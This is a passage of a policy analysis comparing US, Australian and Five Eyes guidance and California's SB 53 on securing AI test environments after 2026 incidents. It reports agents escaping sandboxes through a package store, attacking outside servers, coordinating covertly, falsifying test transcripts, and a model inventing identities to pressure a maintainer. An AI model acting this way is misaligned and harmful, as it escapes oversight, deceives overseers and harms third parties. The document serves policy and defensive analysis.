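The new title follows an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The overlays still cover the same systems.

The two agent overlays are for organisations that use agents, so the overlay for developers is a more natural place for rules on test environments. NIST describes the aim of all five overlays as protecting the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users". If an agent enters another company's servers during a test, that company is not a user, and the tester's assessment is unlikely to cover its information. NIST could still cover such companies by adding SC-7(9), its existing control on outgoing threats to other people's systems, to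 an overlay.

### Agent standards and evaluation practice

Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works on agents and AI model evaluation. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In February 2026 it started the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols for agents, and advancing research on agent security and identity. This research includes ways to establish which agent is acting and what it may do, which is hard when agents share a credential, as OpenAI's agents did.

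According to the law firm Pillsbury, the initiative includes work on testing, evaluation and assurance, meaning methods for assessing an agent's performance, resilience and security. This work concerns the quality of tests. Pillsbury also thinks the initiative could influence what government buyers require, which would give voluntary standards some force. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST asked for information on agent security and planned to publish research and guidance over the following months.

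CAISI's newest document on evaluation is also about test quality. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, such as how much further a novice gets with a cyberattack. A good measure of uplift helps a developer decide which safeguards a model needs, but a test can produce one even on a badly secured network.

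### The response to the 2026 incidents

NIST responded to the incidents on 16 October 2026, when CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls this the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests.

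NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. The limits may be implicit, which matters for the incidents at Anthropic and AISI, where the prompts did not state all of them. The definition also covers training, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The failed attack on OpenAI's package store on 8 May, more than two months before the breach of Hugging Face, would have been at least a near-miss.

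The NSA's announcement (2026) defines an incident more narrowly, as involving "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company relying on this definition might not count an escape that it stopped at its own network boundary. The full document is the better guide, because those early escapes give the tester time to act.

The document's clearest guidance on securing the test environment is "Limit SI agent network access, via a strict allowlist where possible". An allowlist permits only the connections listed on it. Any network access the agent needs should go through a monitored gateway. If OpenAI had applied this to the package store's own internet connection as well as to the sandboxes, the gateway could have revealed requests unrelated to installing software.

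Several other technical controls closely match what went wrong in 2026:

- Testers should use single-use infrastructure where possible and restrict agents to the intended channels for communicating with each other. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared store that lasted from one run to the next.
- They should find and restrict places where an agent could leave something behind, on outside systems as well as their own. One of AISI's agents left directions on GitHub that later agents used.
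- They should expect agents to find and exploit faulty settings and software flaws frequently. OpenAI had based its rules on a milder view of the threat.
- They should decide in advance how to respond to particular situations and build the means to enforce those responses automatically. On 27 June, OpenAI left that decision to its on-call staff.

The words "where possible" weaken two of these recommendations. A tester who wants a realistic test can say that an allowlist is not possible, and the document then sets no minimum beyond the monitored gateway. Anthropic's practices are stricter because they block every connection by default except the one to the model.

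Testers should also have people and AI systems attack the controls before using them, but should use AI systems only if an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. This limit is sensible because an agent told to look for a way out may find one. Its drawback is that capable models have been good at finding escape routes that ordinary checks missed. Testers could let the model attack a physically isolated copy of the environment, although this would not test the real connections. The agencies list the use of AI to attack critical systems' controls as an area for future work.

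The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor the agents, CyberScoop reports. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read. People therefore cannot realistically review every transcript, which strengthens the case for simple alarms on connections to unapproved network addresses.

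The agencies want company executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This suits a restart such as OpenAI's on 7 July, when there was time to ask how the agents had used the store. It works less well in an emergency, because the agent can keep running while staff try to reach an executive. The person on call therefore needs the authority to stop the run before an executive is involved.

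The agencies encourage companies to work with independent outside auditors. According to CyberScoop, critics say OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the companies do not work with more established security firms. METR and Redwood studied why OpenAI's agents acted as they did, but an incident response firm would be better able to assess the network and the staff's decisions.

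### The answers to the eight questions

The table compares the two documents that contain specific security provisions. Both are voluntary, so "yes" means only that an organisation following the document would have to take that measure.

| Question | ETSI EN 304 223 | US guidance of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply before release and inside the company? | Partly. It covers development, but the developer's duty to test covers released models. | Yes, including during training. |
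| Must someone check the isolation before a run? | No. | Partly. Testers attack the controls before first using them, and verify containment before resuming after an incident. |
| Does it restrict outbound access, including through permitted services? | Partly. The AI system gets only the permissions it needs on other systems. | Yes, with an allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway. |
| Must the tester state the permitted targets? | No. | Mostly. The instructions give the scope and limits of the task, but need not list exact addresses. |
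| Does it require live monitoring and a way to stop a run? | No. Operators must keep logs and should analyse them. | Yes. Testers monitor for unexpected activity and build ways to end it quickly. |
| Is it stricter with reduced safeguards? | No, but a changed setting calls for a new look at the risks. | Partly. The guidance is especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. |
| Does it divide duties between developer and evaluator? | Partly. A company must vet an external provider and should ensure that it follows the standard. | Not for the technical controls, which apply to both alike. |
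| Must someone report failures to an authority and to those harmed? | No. Companies should support affected parties after an incident. | Yes, to both, and also to the public. |

The answer on reduced safeguards follows ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), which describes the intended audience. A general emphasis on models with reduced safeguards is less useful than a rule that triggers extra controls whenever a tester disables a filter. The guidance also asks each organisation to set its own severity scores for incidents, and the agencies still have to work out a common scale. Until they do, two companies could rate the same escape differently and so respond differently.

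### CAISI's own tests

CAISI also tests developers' models itself. Cybersecurity Dive reported earlier in 2026 that CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release to see whether their abilities pose cybersecurity risks. Officials from across the government can take part, including in classified settings. NIST later removed its press release about the plan. It was unclear what testing standards CAISI would use, and Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said it would need to define and publish what it was testing for.

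A presidential order of 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), then extended this kind of testing. It gave NIST and other agencies until 1 August to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 4 August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. Hacking tests of this kind led to the incidents of 2026, and more government testing means more environments that have to contain an agent.

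Little is publicly known about how CAISI secures its test environments. As part of a federal agency, it has to apply SP 800-53 to its ordinary systems, and classified systems have separate rules. Its general duties are therefore stricter than a private evaluator's. But if it gave its test network a low impact rating, it would not have to deny traffic by default under those duties. The October guidance could fill this gap if CAISI applied it to itself, since the intended audience includes any organisation that evaluates highly capable agents.

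CAISI may lack the resources and stability to do this well. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a press report that three senior CAISI officials were to work under two White House officials. ABC News reports that critics fear political influence on CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money.

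CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. It still publishes guidance, including the October and November documents. Some test results may have to stay secret because they could help an attacker. That reason is weaker for the basic rules of a test environment, such as whether agents can reach the internet and who can stop a run. AISI disclosed both kinds of information after its incident, and CAISI could do so without waiting for an incident of its own.

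## Guidance from cyber security agencies on agents and their testing

Two of the American agencies behind the October guidance, CISA and the NSA, had given advice on AI agents before the incidents. On 1 May 2026, they and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cyber security guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of these five countries. The guide is about 30 pages long, but only a few lines concern the environments in which agents are tested. The ASD addressed that subject six months later in *Securing AI testing environments*.

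### The joint guide of May 2026

The agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Most of their advice is for an organisation that wants to use an agent in its own business and has to keep attackers from exploiting the agent. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them unrestricted access, and to manage them within existing security programmes.

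The guide sorts the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. In one example, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent relies on and can then change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks include weak separation between agents, and permissions that the system checks only once, at start-up.
- Behaviour risks include agents that reach a goal in a way nobody intended. An agent with the task of keeping a system running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
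- Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools, because one error can spread through all of them.
- Accountability risks arise when long chains of decisions and very large logs make it hard to find out what caused an action.

The recommended controls cover each stage of an agent's life, from design to operation. Each agent should have its own identity and keys. Operators should separate high-risk agents from the rest, deny agents write access to logs, and monitor agents' reasoning and tool use in real time. A person should approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. An appendix recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

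Some of this advice already applied to OpenAI's research environment. The agencies warned that attackers can steal keys that several agents share or that an organisation never changes. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's agents began to misuse a shared credential. But the agencies were mainly concerned about theft by outsiders, so a team that trusted its internal network could have thought the risk was small.

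### What the joint guide recommends for tests

The joint guide presents testing mainly as a way to find out how an agent will behave once deployed. The agencies recommend testing agents with different tools and degrees of autonomy, and repeating the tests throughout development. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They also recommend techniques that bring out an agent's full ability, such as giving it more computing time or picking the best of several attempts. They do not recommend extra containment for these techniques, although OpenAI later found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked.

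The agencies' main recommendation on the test environment is a single line: "Deploy sandbox environments to test agent behaviour before production deployment." They do not specify what the sandbox should block, who should check it, or whether it may connect to the internet. They come closer to addressing containment in their advice on training, where they recommend simulated, controlled environments so that agents can learn the effects of their actions without doing real harm.

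In their advice on software packages, the agencies warn that an agent may bring in untrusted code if it loads new packages while it runs. The agents in OpenAI's July tests instead used the package store to get out of their test environment, and a check for malicious packages would not have stopped them.

A tester could still use several controls that the agencies wrote for agents in everyday use. The agencies list outgoing network connections among the actions that may need a person's approval. They recommend independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs, which could expose the kind of tampering METR found in OpenAI's transcripts. They also recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get past communication barriers, monitors and other safeguards, much like the escape tests Anthropic now requires of its partners.

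Other controls, such as human approval of dangerous actions, need adapting for tests. A hacking test consists largely of actions that would be dangerous on a real system, so requiring a person to approve each one would halt the test. The tester would have to limit the requirement to actions that reach beyond the test environment.

### ASD's advice between the two guides

In a note on harnesses, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates to 13 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) focused mainly on how agents could help defenders. It described the harness as the layer that plans the work, gives the models tools, checks their output and coordinates several agents. It said that a good harness with mid-range models can achieve results comparable to those of the best models. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find and prove software flaws.

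ASD acknowledged that attackers can use the same tools. It did not discuss containment, but its finding matters for testers because it means the danger depends on the harness as well as the model. An environment that can contain one agent may not contain a hundred that share their discoveries. A new harness is therefore as good a reason to review containment as a new model. A rule that covered only tests of the most advanced models would miss some capable combinations of less advanced models and harnesses.

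On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) published a statement about it. ASD stressed that OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off and that this did not reflect normal use. It referred organisations to the joint guide of May. That was reasonable advice for a company deciding whether to adopt an agent, but it offered little to one that had to run tests without safeguards.

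*ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announced separate guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. By November, ASD's definition of a test harness included the controls and monitoring that restrain an agent as well as its tools. These parts can conflict, because each tool or connection an engineer adds to improve an agent's results also gives the agent another possible way out of the test environment. Someone other than that engineer should approve such changes.

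### The November guide to test environments

ASD published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models and agents, or that want to use agents in cyber defence. It focuses on tests where an agent can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, and on tests with reduced safeguards. All the main incidents of 2026 had several of these features.

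The guide is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests and manage their risks, including chief information security officers. This could help with a problem OpenAI had in June, when its on-call staff decided on their own to let a suspicious run continue. A senior manager who has to authorise a test can set conditions in advance for ending it, so the person on call only has to recognise them.

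ASD's first key action is threat modelling, in which testers identify how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. In practice they would list everything the agent can use, assume it uses each item for an unintended purpose, and ask what would stop it. The joint guide also recommends threat modelling, but bases it largely on published lists of attacks against AI systems. In November ASD asked testers to treat the agent itself as a possible source of attack.

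The next action is to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. Expiry limits the damage even if nobody notices the misuse, and revocation lets operators cut off access once they detect it. Expiry and revocation both work better when each run has its own credential.

ASD also wants testers to rehearse their emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop the test. A written procedure may fail under pressure, and a drill might have exposed the fault that kept OpenAI's automatic shutdown from working in September. A drill is most useful if it covers every running copy of the model.

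The guide also covers monitoring, human oversight and planning for incidents. These measures depend on each other, because an operator can stop a run only after learning that something is wrong, and has to know who may decide to stop it. The last key action is to fix vulnerabilities and use lessons from incidents and earlier tests to improve later tests.

### The warning about prompts and built-in safeguards

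ASD warns testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Instructing an agent to stay off the internet does not disconnect it, and the agent may not comply. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an instruction not to attack.

Built-in safeguards have a different weakness, because testers often switch off the classifiers. The model keeps its safety training, but the test may be the first time anyone sees how well that training holds up over a long hacking task.

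An agent may also follow instructions that the tester did not write. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides commands in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. ASD considers prompt injection impossible to fix and urges organisations to put controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. A tester therefore has to assume that something the agent reads may override the prompt.

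Instructions are still worth giving, because the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product made its models far less likely to compromise outside systems. But a company that runs many thousands of tests can expect a few failures, and it needs a network barrier to contain them.

### Both guides and the eight questions

Both documents are voluntary. The answers for the November guide rest on its stated scope and its key actions.

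| Question | Joint guide, May 2026 | ASD's guide, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it apply before release and inside the company? | Partly. It covers development and testing, but most of the controls are for agents in use. | Yes, for tests of hacking ability and tests before use in cyber defence. |
| Must someone check the isolation before a run? | No. It recommends regular tests of whether agents can get past safeguards. | Not among the key actions, which do include testing the shutdown. |
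| Does it restrict outbound access, including through permitted services? | Partly. A person should approve outgoing connections where a mistake would be costly. | Partly. Testers should work out how an agent could misuse network access, and limit its permissions. |
| Must the tester state the permitted targets? | Partly. Operators should set clear objectives and list forbidden actions. | Not among the key actions. |
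| Does it require live monitoring and a way to stop a run? | Yes, for agents in use. | Yes, and operators should rehearse the shutdown. |
| Is it stricter with reduced safeguards? | No. | Yes. These tests are one of its main concerns. |
| Does it divide duties between developer and evaluator? | No. It divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators. | Not among the key actions. |
| Must someone report failures to an authority and to those harmed? | No. It encourages organisations to share information about threats. | No. It covers incident planning but creates no duty to report. |

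The division of duties matters because several developers had hired the same evaluator. The law firm Sibenco concludes from those cases that companies are still responsible for governing the functions they outsource. It also notes that ASD worked with the Australian Institute of Company Directors on guidance for boards, dated 5 August. A board could apply Sibenco's principle by asking who had confirmed that the evaluator's network was closed, a task the key actions do not assign.

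### The November guide applied to OpenAI's July tests

OpenAI's ExploitGym tests fall within the scope of ASD's guide. The agents could run code, held credentials, had a network route through the package store and worked without classifiers.

Short-lived credentials would have made a modest difference. They would have stopped agents from using one shared credential for weeks, but the agents found another way to leave messages soon after OpenAI withdrew that credential. A rehearsed shutdown would have helped at the end of July, when OpenAI was trying to stop every copy of the models involved, but it would not have changed the staff's decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

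Threat modelling could have made the largest difference, especially before the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the package store. A reviewer could have seen the danger without finding the remaining flaw, by assuming that an agent would take control again and checking what the store could then reach. It could reach the internet, with no second barrier in the way.

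It is less certain that OpenAI would have acted on this analysis. ASD's first key action requires testers to look for ways an agent could misuse its access, but does not set the level of protection they must reach. OpenAI had underestimated its agents when it designed the environment, and the same people could have made the same mistake in a threat model. A fixed requirement, such as two independent barriers between the agent and the internet, would depend less on the tester's judgement.

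### Training, production and other gaps in the November guide

ASD's guide focuses on tests of hacking ability, but at least one of the breaches in Australia did not come from such a test. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model got past safeguards during training and broke into a government website for health statistics. A developer could follow ASD's advice on evaluations without changing how it protects its training runs. The same precautions would be useful in training, since OpenAI's agents first attacked the package store there. The narrow focus still has some justification, because all four of Anthropic's known incidents occurred in hacking exercises.

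The guide also does not cover securing production environments, for which ASD refers organisations to the joint guide. The line between testing and production is not always clear. A company may first try a cyber defence agent on a copy of its network and then on a small part of the real one. This pilot is still a test, but the agent is working on live systems. The joint guide does not suit this case well, because it recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and defending a network often does not meet that description. It would be sensible to keep the test controls in place throughout the pilot and relax them only after a separate decision.

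ASD's guide is advice, and Australia has so far added no legal duty to it. The developers in the 2026 incidents are also mostly American. In a review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, two days before ASD published its guide, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this set no reporting rule or start date. The review also found that the government's procedures suit malicious cyber activity and are not designed to identify new kinds of AI incident, so the government could have responded slowly even if a tester had reported an escape promptly.

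### Counterparts in other countries

NIST, the NSA and CISA published comparable guidance in the United States in October, about four weeks before Australia's. The US guidance also covers training, is more specific about network controls, and calls for reports to the authorities and those affected. ASD's guide is narrower, but its key actions put more emphasis on rehearsing the shutdown.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre helped the AI Security Institute rebuild its test environment, and the institute described the changes in October, hoping they would help others. The description covers only what one evaluator did, so other testers have to work out which measures suit their own tests. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* series includes an article on designing harnesses, but it is about applying AI to cyber defence in a controlled way, so it is closer to the July note from ASD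 than to ASD's November guide.

The Canadian and New Zealand agencies do not appear to have issued their own guides to test environments, and the partners in the May guide do not appear to have jointly adopted ASD's. A joint version would give an evaluator with customers in several countries one set of expectations to meet. The agencies would first have to settle some differences, above all over whether the advice should cover training and whom a tester should notify after an escape.

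## California's SB 53 and the incidents it did not cover

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state can seek penalties against large developers that break it. The law was in force during all the incidents of 2026, but a state official told lawmakers in August that it did not require OpenAI to report its breach of Hugging Face. The wording of the law largely supports that view.

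### Whom SB 53 binds and what it requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all exceed that threshold.

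Many of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large developer has three main duties:

- It must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk, and then follow it.
- It must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The default is every three months, but the developer can set another reasonable schedule.
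- It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty also applies to smaller frontier developers.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer by who trains the model, so it leaves out evaluators that only test other companies' models, such as Irregular and AISI. But a developer must report incidents involving its frontier models wherever they happen. If one of Anthropic's models escaped control during a test at Irregular and someone was hurt, Anthropic would have to report it. The duty also covers unreleased models, so the research prototype behind most of the July breach falls within the law if OpenAI trained it with enough computing power.

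Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a model. Giving a model to an outside evaluator for testing does not count as a release, so Anthropic could give Irregular an unreleased model without first publishing a report.

### Three categories that require actual harm

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared it with all four in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that three clearly did not fit, because each requires serious harm that had not occurred.

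One category concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that anyone needs to run a copy. If someone accesses, changes or steals the weights without permission, the developer must report it only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft of an entire frontier model is therefore not reportable under this category by itself. In July the agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. Even if that had given them access to weights, the developer would not have had to report it under this category, because nobody was hurt.

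The separate whistleblower provisions of SB 53 define the same category more broadly, to include damage to property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not change what a developer has to report.

Another category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The July breach fits this list well, because hundreds of agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company's servers without human direction.

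The damage to Hugging Face was serious but fell far short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The law counts intangible property, so stolen code and data can add to the total, but it excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares.

The third category is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's agents broke through their network restrictions and kept running without the company's knowledge, which most people would probably call a loss of control. But this category again requires death or injury, so a developer has to decide whether an incident was a loss of control only if someone was killed or hurt.

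### The category on deceiving the developer

The remaining category is the only one that does not require actual harm. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might have deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions to obtain stolen answers, but might equally have used every means available to finish the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception became stronger on 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research reported that some agents had falsified the record of what they ran, which is deception in an ordinary sense.

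It is less clear whether they did it to defeat controls or monitoring. The tampering targeted the program that scored the test, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A developer could argue that a scorer measures ability and does not control anything. But the category does not require the deception to succeed, and a scorer that checks for cheating is a kind of monitor.

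Sources disagree about whether the law's exclusion for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. Their reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so a test of something else is not excluded merely because it is a test. The exclusion does not apply to the agents that misused the package store in May, because they were in training.

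The broader reading would exclude deception during every hacking test. Developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards during these tests, so the law would not cover deception where it is most likely to lead to an escape. The narrower exclusion makes sense, because a researcher who sets out to provoke deception should not have to report each success to the state.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena regard the breach as far removed from an event that would kill dozens of people or destroy $1 billion of property. They acknowledge that it showed dangerous ability, but point out that most improvements in AI models do the same. One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the law names a cyberattack without human oversight as one route to catastrophe, and the July agents had carried one out against a well-known technology company.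 But SB 53 sets no measure for a "materially increased" risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies, so a company that would rather not report has wide discretion to decide that the event does not qualify.

Arnold and Llerena object to this design as a whole. Someone often has to investigate an event to learn whether a model was deceptive or what risk the event revealed, and an incident report is meant to start that investigation. SB 53 makes the developer answer those questions before the state learns that anything has happened.

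### The state's answer and Senator Wiener's criticism

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow spoke 16 days before the evidence of falsified transcripts became public. The office later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company.

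That fairly describes what the legislature passed. A low reporting threshold could also overwhelm a small office with reports of failed logins and blocked connections. But the July breach was far from routine, and the office could set aside minor reports more easily than it can learn of incidents that nobody has to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

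The narrow scope was a deliberate compromise. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote shortly before the bill passed, lists changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press also reported that lawmakers had weakened a provision on hacking incidents.

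State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener has mainly criticized the veto. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law, though the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach because it gave the state several ways to act. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

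SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, both of which are relevant to what went wrong. An auditor might have asked who could stop a test and whether that person had a full list of running models, which OpenAI lacked in late July. It is less certain that an audit would have prevented the breach, because an annual review could easily have missed a package store that became dangerous within a few weeks.

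The reply from Newsom's office is only partly convincing. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to three definitions, all about which models and companies the law covers. The definition of a critical safety incident is not among them, so the office's answer to the next breach would be the same unless the legislature acts. OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

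### What a report would have achieved

If the July breach had been reportable, the state would have learned little from the report. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, so it would have had until 4 August to report, two weeks after it told the public. A report has to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary technical report contains far more. SB 53 also does not require a developer to warn a company whose systems its agents have entered.

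The public would not have seen the report either. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law, and Cal OES publishes only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Cal OES may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

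A reporting duty matters most when a company would otherwise stay silent, as happened several times in 2026. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident or those at Anthropic and Meta. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project. This was plainly deceptive, but the law counts only deception of the developer, and the maintainer was an outsider.

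*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies check what they say. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In July this checking barely worked, because the state relied on what OpenAI chose to publish and on outside researchers who had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation.

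### The framework and the security of test environments

SB 53's duty to publish and follow a framework may affect test environments more than its reporting duty does. The framework must address ten subjects, but containment during tests is not one of them. The subject that seems closest, cybersecurity, covers only protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering, so a company could secure its weights and still leave an agent free to reach the internet.

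Two other subjects that the framework must cover are more useful. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 does not define internal use, but a hacking test on the company's own machines is a natural example. It is less clear whether a test at an outside evaluator counts. The framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards and of best practices that the industry agrees on. Under this requirement, a developer could adopt the network controls that NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended in October.

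According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks it covers. A developer's framework could therefore accurately describe weak test security and still comply.

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, whether or not anyone suffers harm. Suppose the framework states that staff will try to reach an outside address from every machine before each hacking test. If staff skip the check, the Attorney General can sue even if the agent stays inside the test environment. A firm promise in the framework would therefore make a voluntary practice enforceable without new legislation.

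An earlier dispute depended heavily on the law's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law sets a very low minimum, which he described as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law.

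This gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible. "We isolate high-risk tests appropriately" is nearly impossible to break, while a promise of two independent network barriers is risky because it is easy to check. A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's August controls and Anthropic's practices for its testing partners would come under this duty only if the companies added them to their frameworks.

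SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might have trouble relying on that exception if it told the state its tests were isolated even though its own staff had seen agents access the internet.

The summaries of internal risk are a weaker tool because the developer must summarize "any assessment" but can avoid sending a summary by not doing one. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less carefully, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessments.

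Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their directors and officers at least quarterly. Staff could have used the channel to alert OpenAI's directors to the warning signs in May, but only if somebody had already connected those signs with a catastrophic risk. The protection excludes contractors, so staff at an outside evaluator could not rely on it to report an open connection.

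### The laws in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted laws on the same model, both taking effect on 1 January 2027. Neither would have required OpenAI to report the July breach had it been in force. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, repeats California's four categories, including the exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception. Arnold and Llerena describe the Illinois definition as also identical to California's.

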